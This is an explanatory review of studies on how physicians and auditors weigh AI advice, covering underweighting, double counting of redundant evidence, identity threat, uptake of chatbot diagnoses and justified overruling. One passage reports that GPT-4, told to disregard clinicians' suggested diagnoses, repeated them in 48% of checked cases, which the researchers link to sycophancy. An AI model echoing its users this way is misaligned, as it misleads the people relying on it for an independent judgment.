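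Huang and colleagues fitted an equation like the one used for the radiologists. A weight of 1 means that the physician used a result exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. For the dipstick, the weights were 1.07 on positive results and 1.12 on negative ones. For the AI, they were 0.87 and 0.55. The table applies these weights to a physician who starts at 50%.

| Result | Bayes' theorem | Physicians with the dipstick | Physicians with the AI |
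|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians given a dipstick result came close to the right answer whether it was positive or negative. Those given an AI result moved their estimates 15 points up if it was positive and 15 points down if it was negative, as if the two results were equally informative. The upward move was nearly right, but the downward move was much too small. When physicians who ignored their test were excluded, the remaining AI group responded to a positive result as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but still gave negative results too little weight.

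Huang and colleagues think the physicians lacked a rule of thumb for the AI. Medical training teaches that a negative result on a highly sensitive test helps rule out a disease, and that the leukocyte test in particular is good for this. The physicians apparently couldn't work out a similar rule for the AI from the two percentages on the screen.

Other explanations fit less well. People's tendency to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence would explain the AI figures alone, but not why physicians responded correctly to dipstick results that were exactly as strong. General caution about a new tool would also have reduced the response to positive results, but physicians who used the AI showed no such reduction.

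Fear of missing an infection is harder to exclude as an explanation. A physician might understand that the negative result is informative and still not want to rely on an unfamiliar tool to rule out an infection. Huang and colleagues reply that such a fear should make negative results move physicians less than positive ones, but the two moved them by the same amount. The reply isn't conclusive, because a negative result carries more information than a positive one, and a moderate fear could happen to offset exactly that difference.

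The weak response to negative results also affected treatment. Physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative result if it came from the AI rather than the dipstick. Prescribing after a negative result was 31% higher with the AI, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.09). There was no clear difference after a positive result. The patients were invented, so we can't tell which prescriptions were mistakes. But a clinic that replaced the dipstick with an equally accurate AI might prescribe more antibiotics.

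Huang and colleagues suggest designing the AI around this habit. The developer of a yes-or-no tool chooses the level of risk at which it gives a positive result, and could set that level so that sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both were 70%, for example, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, and a negative result would have the inverse. A physician who treated the two results as equally informative would then be right. But such a tool would miss 30% of infections, compared with 20% for the one in the experiment.

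### The physicians who ignored the AI

The researchers linked the survey to Danish administrative records to see who had ignored the AI. These physicians tended to work in clinics with more telephone consultations, fewer email or video consultations, and less use of microscopy. Age, gender and familiarity with generative AI made no difference. Their clinics followed prescribing guidelines about as well as other clinics and had similar rates of avoidable hospital admissions. Ignoring the AI therefore doesn't seem to be a sign of an especially good or poor physician, as far as clinic records can measure that.

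After the six patients, the researchers asked the physicians what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Physicians who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or that it had more data than they did, were more likely to have used it. Those who expressed distrust, or said they could not see how the tool reached its answer, were more likely to have ignored it. "I don't trust AI yet," one wrote. Such comments suggest that the word "AI" mattered as well as the newness of the test, although people explaining a choice afterwards may be justifying it. None of the physicians mentioned legal liability, which may reflect how rarely Danish physicians face malpractice claims.

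The average weights of 0.87 and 0.55 therefore describe few individual physicians. Better instruction in reading a negative result might help those who already use the AI, but it would do little for the third who had decided not to use it. Huang and colleagues think information about the data behind the tool and how it works might persuade them. The physicians also encountered the tool only once, with no chance to see whether it was right. They might have come to accept it with use, as Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists did.

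### When the AI's result already includes the dipstick

In practice, a physician would often see both results. In the last part of the experiment, the researchers showed all the physicians three more patients with weak symptoms, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. They told some physicians that the AI had not used the dipstick, so the two results were separate evidence. They told the others that the AI's prediction already included the dipstick result, and repeated this on every screen.

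This information should have made a large difference. Some of the physicians learned that the AI had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the dipstick a ratio of 2. Suppose a physician starts with a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and both results are positive. If the results are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, or 60%. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick, the dipstick adds nothing and the odds become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or 43%.

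The physicians changed their estimates by almost the same amount whether or not the AI's result included the dipstick. Someone who followed Bayes' theorem would have changed them by 7.3 points less, on average, when it did. The margin of error ruled out a reduction of more than 3 points. Radiologists had made the same kind of error, signal dependence neglect, when they counted an X-ray twice. Those radiologists had to work out the overlap themselves, whereas the Danish physicians were told about it in writing.

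As a result, physicians who underweighted the AI when they saw it alone could overweight it when they also saw the dipstick result. Their estimates moved 1.28 times as far (in log-odds) as the evidence warranted when the AI's result already included a positive dipstick, but 0.76 times as far when the two positive results were independent. Because the size of the error depended on what else physicians were looking at, a single figure for how much they trust AI would not capture this pattern.

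Huang and colleagues also compared each physician's prescribing for similar patients in the two parts of the survey. Prescriptions almost doubled when a redundant positive dipstick accompanied the AI's positive result, compared with the same AI result alone. The two parts always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have contributed. Few of these patients were getting antibiotics to begin with, so the comparison could detect a rise in prescribing but hardly a fall.

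More than three quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, even when the AI had used it. Fewer than 30% said they could read a dipstick better than the AI could, which would be a reason to look at it themselves, and leaving those physicians out did not change the result. A clinic could prevent the double counting by hiding the dipstick result, but most physicians want to see it. It could also use an AI that relies only on information the physician doesn't have.

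### Auditors and a bank's loan losses

Experiments with auditors come closer to the 2019 definition of algorithm aversion, because they compare an AI with a human expert. Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair, and some of the most important numbers in those accounts are estimates. A bank, for example, has to estimate how much money its borrowers will never repay and set aside an allowance for these losses. A smaller allowance raises reported earnings, so management has a reason to keep it low. The audit firm's valuation specialists often produce a separate estimate, and the auditor can then propose adjusting the client's figure.

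In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence against a client's estimate and told them it came from either a human specialist or the firm's AI system. Auditors who thought it came from the AI proposed smaller adjustments. The difference was largest when the client had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

The amounts below are from a 2019 draft of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, which calls the client's more objective method "more structured". The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, averaging about four years' experience. They took charge of auditing an imaginary bank whose earnings were overstated by $28 million, according to their own firm's evidence. The firm and the bank disagreed about the value of the property securing the bank's loans. The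 firm had consulted three indices of commercial property prices, and the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values.

All participants saw the same report from their firm. Some learned that in-house specialists had produced the underlying loan grades, and others that the firm's "Amadeus System" had. The researchers described the two sources in matching language and said that the firm approved of both. They also varied how the bank had made its estimate. In one version, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly to every property. In the other, it relied on the judgment of its loan officers and credit analysts. The bank's figures and management's room to bias them were the same in both versions.

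The table shows the average adjustment in each group, and the share of the $28 million that it represents.

| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from a human specialist | Evidence from the firm's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market data applied uniformly | $19.8 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |
| Judgment of bank staff | $22.1 million (79%) | $19.9 million (71%) |

When the client, a bank, had based its estimate on market data, auditors with the AI's evidence moved 40% of the way from that estimate to their firm's figure, compared with 71% for auditors with a human specialist's evidence. These percentages resemble a weight of advice, except that the starting point is the client's estimate and not the auditor's own. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgment, the source of the opposing evidence made no clear difference.

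The auditors' ratings suggest a more specific explanation than a general dislike of AI, which would have lowered both figures in the AI column. Auditors rated the bank's evidence as higher quality when it came from market data, whichever source had produced their own firm's evidence. But the higher rating led to clearly smaller adjustments only when their firm's evidence came from the AI. When it came from a human specialist, auditors could rate the bank's evidence highly and still require most of the adjustment. Both groups agreed almost equally that their firm considered the source credible (5.6 out of 7 for the AI and 5.9 for the specialists), though that question was about the firm's opinion and not their own.

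The $8.6 million gap in the market-data version is large and statistically clear, but whether it depends on the client's method is less certain. The researchers excluded 29 people who misidentified the source of the evidence or the client's method, and when all 199 responses were included, the dependence on method was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of participants had used AI on an audit, so the size of the gap in 2019 may also be a poor guide to its size among auditors who now use AI regularly.

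The experiment shows that auditors discounted evidence because of its source. It doesn't prove that the auditors who saw the AI's evidence adjusted too little, since those who saw the human specialist's evidence may have adjusted too much. Neither group can be marked right or wrong because the value of the property behind a bank's loans depends on judgment. Ulla and Commerford (2023) write in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* that nobody may ever know the correct figure for estimates like this.

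The details of the case support the larger adjustment, because the bank had left out the one index that hurt it, but a regulator could reasonably worry about both groups. Regulators have criticised auditors for ignoring their human specialists, and some have also warned that auditors will rely too heavily on new technology.

### Detailed explanations and algorithms that learn

If auditors use the source of evidence as a shortcut when they know little else about it, telling them more about the evidence should make the source matter less. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested this with 98 audit managers in a case about an imaginary car and property insurer. The insurer's management expected driving after the pandemic to stay 16% below its historical level, while the audit firm's specialist expected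 only 10%. More driving means more accidents and claims, so the specialist thought the insurer had set aside $28 million too little.

As before, the specialist was either a group of people or an AI system. Some managers got a brief outline of how the specialist had reached its estimate, and others got the same outline plus a section on the factors behind the driving forecast.

| Explanation | Adjustment with human specialist | Adjustment with AI |
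|---|---|---|
| Brief | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Detailed | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

With the brief explanation, the average adjustment was $6.4 million larger for the human specialist than for the AI. This gap disappeared with the detailed explanation, which raised the average adjustment by about $3.9 million for the AI and lowered it by about $3.5 million for the human specialist. Because only part of the change was on the AI's side, the result doesn't establish that explanations cure aversion to AI. With about 100 people in four groups, neither change was statistically clear by itself.

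Commerford and Holman had predicted the fall on the human side, because they thought auditors tend to accept a human expert's word without examining it, and that more detail would give the auditors something to criticise. If so, some of the gap in the brief version came from too much deference to people rather than too little trust in the AI. In any of these experiments, researchers who treat the response to a human adviser as correct will count the whole gap as aversion. Commerford and Holman's experiment doesn't show whether explanations help physicians tell good AI advice from bad, because they gave all the managers the same evidence and could measure only how far the managers relied on it.

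Ulla and Commerford asked whether the kind of AI matters. They had 100 experienced auditors check an oil and gas company's valuation of a drilling patent. The audit firm's software estimated that the company had overstated its earnings by $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the software used fixed rules, and others that it learned from new data and improved over time. The auditors also saw forecasts of natural gas prices, which affect the patent's value. The forecasts had the same average in both versions of the study, but they were close together in one and far apart in the other.

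When gas prices were highly uncertain, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million on the evidence of the learning software and $4.97 million on that of the fixed software. This difference was borderline, with a p-value of 0.06 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. When prices were fairly predictable, the averages were $5.74 million with the learning software and $6.73 million with the fixed software, a difference that could easily be chance. The second experiment found the same preference for the learning software among 145 people with business degrees, who estimated the patent's value themselves before seeing the software's estimate. *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies Business, 2025) describes the same pattern in the version later published in *The Accounting Review*.

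Neither experiment included a human specialist, so neither measured algorithm aversion. But they help to separate Antoniou's two motives, doubt about an algorithm's ability and dislike of using it. The auditors seem to have considered whether the software could handle the problem. Giving less weight to software that cannot adjust to new conditions could be sensible when a market is volatile. A plain dislike of machines would not explain why the auditors preferred the learning software only when prices were hard to predict. Practitioners had expected auditors to be put off by such software because it changes its own rules, which makes it harder to document and check.

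### A threat to professional identity

*Coping with changing skill requirements* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025) proposes that advice relying heavily on AI may remind experienced auditors that their own expertise is losing value. They can defend themselves by deciding that the advice isn't very good, largely regardless of its quality. Audit firms keep telling their staff how important AI and data analysis have become, but many experienced auditors consider these their weakest skills, since they built their careers on knowledge of accounting rules and on professional judgment.

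The researchers tested this in two experiments with experienced auditors from firms in the Netherlands. The auditors took part in person, with pen and paper, at their firms and at training events (Moone, 2026, *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*). They first ranked their own professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analysis and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skills, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. Others wrote about their weakest.

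The auditors then turned to what they believed was an unrelated task. A client had proposed a discount rate, the annual percentage used to convert future income into a value today. The rate was aggressive, meaning it favoured the client, and a valuation specialist told the auditors so. The specialist was human and reached the same conclusion in every version. The versions differed only in whether the specialist's reliance on AI was lower or higher.

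Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) report in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave a specialist's advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent and the advice as lower in quality, although the specialist's qualifications were the same in every version. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice for relying on AI. The first group's defensiveness led them to discount the specialist's advice, which made them more willing to accept the client's aggressive figure.

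The first experiment did not show whether writing about strengths had increased the weight auditors gave to AI-based advice or writing about weaknesses had reduced it. The second experiment therefore added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the advice more weight than this group did. This result makes it more likely that some auditors feel threatened without any prompting, and one of the researchers suggests that this may be normal for many people in the profession.

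In these experiments, the auditors also marked down a human colleague for using AI, which differs from choosing between a human and a machine. Doubts about whether a machine can understand a client's business would apply less strongly here, because a qualified person had examined the evidence and endorsed the conclusion.

Caution could also explain these results, without any threat to identity. Writing about weak data skills could have reminded auditors that they couldn't check work that relied on AI, which would give them a reason to be careful with it. Their low opinion of the specialist fits both explanations, since an auditor who sincerely doubts AI would also think less of an expert who relies on it. The effect of writing about strengths is harder to explain this way, because the exercise taught the auditors nothing about AI, but it may have made them more confident that they could judge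 the advice on its merits.

The survey of Danish physicians was not designed to test this explanation, and its evidence is mixed. Physicians in less digital clinics ignored the AI more often, as one would expect if people resist tools that expose their weak skills. But older physicians, who have spent longer building traditional expertise, were no more likely to ignore it than younger ones. In written comments, physicians expressed distrust of the tool but did not mention feeling threatened, though few people would say so in a survey.

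Peecher and colleagues suggest that audit firms remind staff of the lasting value of their traditional skills while training them in new ones. They also recommend the term "skill building" over "upskilling", which can imply that people lack skills now. The writing exercise made the auditors rely more on AI-based advice. In these experiments that was probably an improvement, because the client's rate was aggressive and the specialist was right to object. But the auditors never received AI-based advice that was wrong, so the exercise might also have made them more willing to accept a mistake.

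## Why a chatbot's correct diagnosis fails to change a physician's answer

In the experiments described so far, professionals received the AI's advice without asking for it. A physician who consults a chatbot such as ChatGPT has to write a question first, and the reply depends on what she writes. She may therefore never see the correct diagnosis that the chatbot could have given her.

Much of the debate about physicians and chatbots goes back to a 2024 trial in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored far higher by itself than physicians did with its help. The trial did not measure whether the physicians saw correct diagnoses and rejected them, though that is a common explanation for the result. Two trials from 2026 did measure this, and found that when physicians were wrong and the AI was right, the physicians failed to correct their answer about half the time in one trial and about a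 third of the time in the other.

### The trial of GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023. About half were fully trained and the rest were residents, and most worked in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4.

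The cases described real patients and had been kept unpublished since the 1990s, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Medical Brief's *AI chatbots outstrip doctors in diagnoses* describes one that the researchers have since released as an example. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after a procedure to widen a coronary artery, for which he received the blood thinner heparin. He feels feverish, he has become anaemic, and waste products are building up in his blood. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which bits of cholesterol break off from an artery wall and block other blood vessels.

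For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps, such as further tests. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group wrote them.

The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a moderate benefit remains possible. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the cases directly, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4, with a wide confidence interval (2 to 30).

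### Where the claim about rejected advice comes from

These scores are for whole groups, so they don't show whether any physician saw a correct diagnosis and rejected it. Goh and colleagues did not count such cases in the paper. They suggested that GPT-4 did better alone because its answers depend heavily on how people phrase the question. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* states that many physicians disagreed with GPT-4's diagnosis or didn't consider it, but this is an inference from the difference in scores.

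Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, provides better evidence. He read the logs of the physicians' chats after seeing the results. "They didn't listen to AI when it told them things they didn't agree with," he told the New York Times, whose report Medical Brief summarises. His statement deserves some weight because he read the conversations, but he gave no figures and did not say how often the chatbot was right when a physician disagreed with it.

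Another of the researchers, Jonathan Chen, read the logs and noticed a different problem. Many physicians had used GPT-4 like a search engine, asking, for example, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. Only a fraction had realised that they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer. If Chen is right, GPT-4 never gave many of the physicians a correct diagnosis that they could reject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, concludes that both explanations remain untested hypotheses for this trial.

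GPT-4 can fail to correct a physician's diagnosis for any of four reasons: she may not give it the relevant facts, it may not reply with the right diagnosis, she may not notice that diagnosis in the reply, or she may notice it but keep her own.

### What the physician asks

Suppose a physician thinks the 76-year-old man is bleeding internally because of heparin. She might ask GPT-4 only about heparin's side effects and get an accurate answer that doesn't mention cholesterol.

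Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, looked for signs of this in the chat logs from the diagnosis trial and from a later trial of treatment decisions. They sorted 253 cases by how much of the case the physician had given to GPT-4. Physicians pasted in the whole case, pasted in parts, summarised it in their own words, or typed short queries. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the most common approaches. No approach was associated with higher scores, although the researchers had expected physicians who supplied more information to score higher.

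This is evidence against the idea that incomplete prompts explain most of the gap, but it isn't conclusive, because the physicians chose their own approach for each case. In interviews, physicians said they often typed short queries when they already had a good idea of the answer and needed only a few facts. If they pasted in the whole case mainly when they were stuck, those cases would have been harder for them, which could hide a real benefit of pasting.

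In four of the six cases in the diagnosis trial, one or two physicians per case did not use GPT-4.

### What the chatbot answers

GPT-4 scored 92% with the researchers' prompt. Siden and colleagues did not check the replies physicians received in their own chats, so we don't know how many contained the right diagnosis.

A physician can also make the chatbot's reply less useful by including her own opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its view with the clinician's and point out any disagreements. Some clinicians asked for its analysis first, while others pasted in their own answers with the case.

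In a sample of 58 cases the researchers checked, GPT-4's list of five diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. It had been instructed to disregard them. Repeating all three left room for only two new diagnoses. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who mentions that she suspects a bleed may therefore get a reply that appears to confirm it.

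### Whether the physician notices the answer

Physicians may miss the right diagnosis in a chatbot's reply, which can be long and list several possibilities. Two of the physicians whom Siden and colleagues interviewed had pasted in a whole case and found the reply too wordy to be very helpful. None of these trials tracked what physicians read, so the evidence that they miss the diagnosis is indirect.

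In a study of members of the public, chatbots often suggested the right diagnosis at some point in the conversation, but the user was no longer considering it by the end, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. The users may have overlooked the diagnosis or decided against it. They also lacked a physician's training, which would have helped them recognise its importance.

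*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for a language model's advice on radiology cases and found that the format had a large effect on physicians. Those who received a standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who received a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though neither difference was statistically clear.

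### Whether the physician accepts the answer

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested whether physicians would change their diagnoses of difficult kidney cases after seeing a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5. The 97 participants were mostly French kidney specialists. Those in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so poor prompting by participants could not explain the results.

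In 178 responses, the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The physicians corrected 85 of these answers and stayed wrong in the other 93 (52%), which the researchers call a failure of uptake. In some of the 93, the physician may have misread or skimmed the suggestion rather than deliberately rejected it. But the suggestion was short and fixed, so it was much harder to miss than a remark buried in a long chat.

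Physicians in the AI group listed the correct diagnosis 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestion and 57.5% afterwards. Physicians without AI listed it 37.2% of the time. The AI group's low starting point could be chance, but these physicians may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. If so, they would have corrected some of those answers without GPT-5, and the 85 corrections overstate how often it persuaded them.

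*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 46 dermatology physicians and multiple-choice questions. The AI system, CORA, was built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout and could search medical texts and cite passages from them. Each physician chose an answer, saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and could then change their own.

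When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). The rate was 77% when they judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer and 34% when they judged that none did. This suggests that physicians are more willing to accept a correct answer when they can see evidence for it. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to find support for it.

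Apparent support also made physicians easier to mislead. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a passage supported it. The numbers are small, but citations may increase reliance on wrong advice as well as right advice.

Physicians sometimes decide whether to accept a chatbot's answer by comparing it with what they already know. The title of an interview study by Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, comes from a physician who described doing this. Bentegeac and colleagues cite the study as evidence that physicians filter AI output through their existing reasoning. Such checking can catch the chatbot's mistakes, but it works poorly when the physician is wrong because she doesn't know enough about the disease. For example, a physician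 who has never seen a cholesterol embolism may find that diagnosis implausible for the same reason she didn't think of it herself.

The evidence is mixed on whether specialists resist advice more than other physicians. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. But in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians gained almost as much from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, as their less senior colleagues did. The seniors went from 59% to 83% correct and the others from 42% to 69%. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference by experience or specialty, though their trial was too small to rule one out.

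### Training and the scoring rubric

Goh and colleagues gave their participants no training in using GPT-4, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once. Lack of practice could have caused problems at every step. Among physicians who used such models more than monthly, those with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it, while less frequent users scored no higher with it. Both estimates are too uncertain to show that experience helped.

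The trial by Everett and colleagues had more encouraging results. A facilitator showed the clinicians how to paste in the whole case, and GPT-4 set out its disagreements with them. They averaged 85% when GPT-4 gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using only conventional resources. The trial used the same cases as the earlier one and a model from the same family, but its clinicians were more used to chatbots. It also tested the facilitator's demonstration and GPT-4's special instructions together, so it can't separate their effects.

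Bentegeac and colleagues also mention a trial in a lower-middle-income country where physicians took a course in using AI. Those with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. That comparison measures how much the model helped trained physicians, but not how much the course contributed.

The scoring may also have exaggerated GPT-4's lead by rewarding it for writing everything out. Of the rubric's 19 points, 12 were for the findings for and against each diagnosis, 3 for the three possible diagnoses, 2 for the final diagnosis, and 2 for the next steps. A physician who got everything else right but left out the findings against her diagnoses would lose 6 points and score 68%. Chen told Stanford HAI that physicians who feel they have the diagnosis may not "waste time or space" on explaining it.

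The gap between 76% and 92% is therefore a poor measure of how often physicians missed a diagnosis that GPT-4 found. When Goh and colleagues scored only the final diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right as those without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, which is compatible with a large benefit or none. But the rubric can't explain the results with GPT-5, because Bentegeac and colleagues scored only whether the correct diagnosis was on the physician's list. Their physicians still scored about 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone.

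### Why GPT-4 seemed to help more with treatment

The same research group also tested GPT-4 on decisions about treatment and further tests. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases that gave new information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the physicians who used it nearly matched it.

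One possible reason is that treatment decisions often have no single right answer, as Rodman points out in Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025). If a scan happens to reveal a 2 cm lump in a patient's lung, for example, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be better for someone with a short life expectancy. A physician can add GPT-4's point about follow-up to her plan without removing anything, but she has to abandon her own final diagnosis to accept a different one.

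This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and some of the evidence doesn't fit. The treatment cases included some diagnostic questions, and physicians with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher on those and 6 points higher on the treatment questions. If physicians particularly resisted advice about diagnosis, they should have gained less on the diagnostic questions. In interviews with Siden and colleagues, physicians generally disliked GPT-4's answers to treatment cases because they found them too broad, and said they relied more on their own experience.

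The two trials may be consistent. The confidence interval in the diagnosis trial extended to 8 points, so the true benefit could have been as large as the 6.5 points found in the treatment trial. GPT-4's lead over unassisted physicians was also smaller on treatment (about 7 points) than on diagnosis (16 points), so there was less potential improvement for physicians to miss.

The treatment rubric also favoured thorough answers, since it gave credit for good suggestions and deducted nothing for bad ones. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for time left a benefit of 5.4 points, but using a chatbot may also make physicians stop and think in a way that this adjustment doesn't account for. Stanford University (2025) describes the cause of the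 improvement as "up for debate".

### Whether the gap has persisted

The table compares physicians without AI, physicians with AI, and the AI alone. The trials used different cases and scoring methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Trial | AI | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
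| Same group, treatment | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA (Llama-4 Scout) | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

The last figure for CORA, calculated from the study's counts of who was right and wrong, is the score the physicians would have gotten by copying CORA every time.

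In all five trials, the AI alone had the highest score. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several of them, also concludes that a strong model does not guarantee a better result for the physician and the AI together. Physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in the first trial, but they improved clearly in the other four. In the treatment trial and the trial by Everett and colleagues, the remaining gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance.

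A newer model doesn't close the gap by itself, since GPT-5 still scored about 20 points higher than the physicians who saw its suggestions. The AI's advantage may also be smaller in practice than in these trials, where someone had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them down.

The dermatology trial suggests how much physicians could gain from accepting advice more selectively. If they had adopted every correct answer from CORA and otherwise kept their own correct ones, they would have been right 94% of the time, well above CORA's own score. They fell 84 answers short of that, and in 61 of those cases the physician had not adopted CORA's correct answer.

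## When overruling the AI is justified

A physician who rejects an AI's correct diagnosis may still have decided well given what she knew. Even if the AI is more accurate than she is on average, she can be right to overrule it in three situations. She may know something relevant that isn't in the AI's data. The recommendation may treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad when one is much worse. Or she may have evidence that the AI has made an error about this patient.

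### A worked example

Suppose a calibrated AI estimates an 80% probability that a patient has an infection, or odds of 4 to 1, and recommends treatment. The physician knows a fact that the AI didn't have, and this fact is six times as common among patients without the infection as among those with it. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 1/6 lowers them to about 0.67 to 1, a probability of 40%.

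Whether she should treat at 40% depends on the cost of each error. Treatment is the better choice when the probability is above

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and she should overrule the AI. Among 100 such patients, treating everyone would cause 60 false alarms, while treating nobody would miss 40 infections. If a missed infection is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, and she should follow the advice. Treating nobody would then do as much harm as 160 false alarms.

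She was right to lower the probability from 80% to 40% under either set of costs, so her final decision alone wouldn't show whether she had weighed the evidence well. To justify overruling an 80% prediction, her fact also had to be strong, with a likelihood ratio below 1/4 under equal costs or below 1/16 under the four-to-one costs.

If the AI had already used test results closely linked to the fact, the fact would add less information, and the remaining ratio might be only 1/2. The probability would then be 67%, and overruling the AI would be a mistake even if both kinds of error were equally harmful. In medicine, the most obvious source of such facts is clinical history, which seemed to help the radiologists in the CheXpert experiment slightly.

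The harm done by different errors can justify overruling an AI even when the professional has no information the AI lacks. If the treatment were a dangerous operation, and an unnecessary operation were nine times as bad as a missed case, operating would be justified only when the probability of disease was above 90%. A surgeon could accept the AI's estimate of 80% and still refuse to operate.

### Reasons to distrust one particular output

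*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for letting a judge override an algorithm: errors in the data, and unusual facts that make the algorithm unreliable for that case. Suppose, for example, that an AI gives a patient an 80% chance of infection, but the physician notices that it may have used another patient's test results. If 20% of patients have the infection and she knows nothing else about this one, the right probability is 20% if the results were mixed up and 80% if they weren't. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing an infection, she should overrule the AI once she thinks a mix-up is more likely than not, because the overall chance of infection is then below 50%.

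Knowing that the AI is sometimes wrong doesn't justify overruling it. If the AI gives a calibrated 80% chance of infection, that figure already allows for the 20 in 100 such patients who turn out not to have one, and a physician who lowers it because the AI can be wrong counts the same doubt twice. She needs evidence about the particular patient. But professionals who look for something unusual can find it in almost any case, so researchers have to test whether they recognise real exceptions.

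### Why records rarely show which overrulings were mistakes

Hospitals and courts have records of thousands of decisions in which someone overruled an algorithm, but it's hard to tell which were mistakes, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the true outcome. If a physician rejects a recommendation to biopsy a lump, there is no tissue sample to show whether she was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the records contain the true outcome, or "label", only for the cases someone chose to test, treat or release.

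An American bail judge decides whether to release a defendant or jail them until trial, often with a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. If the judge releases someone against the recommendation and the police arrest that person again, the mistake is on record, but nobody learns how a person she jailed against the recommendation would have behaved if released.

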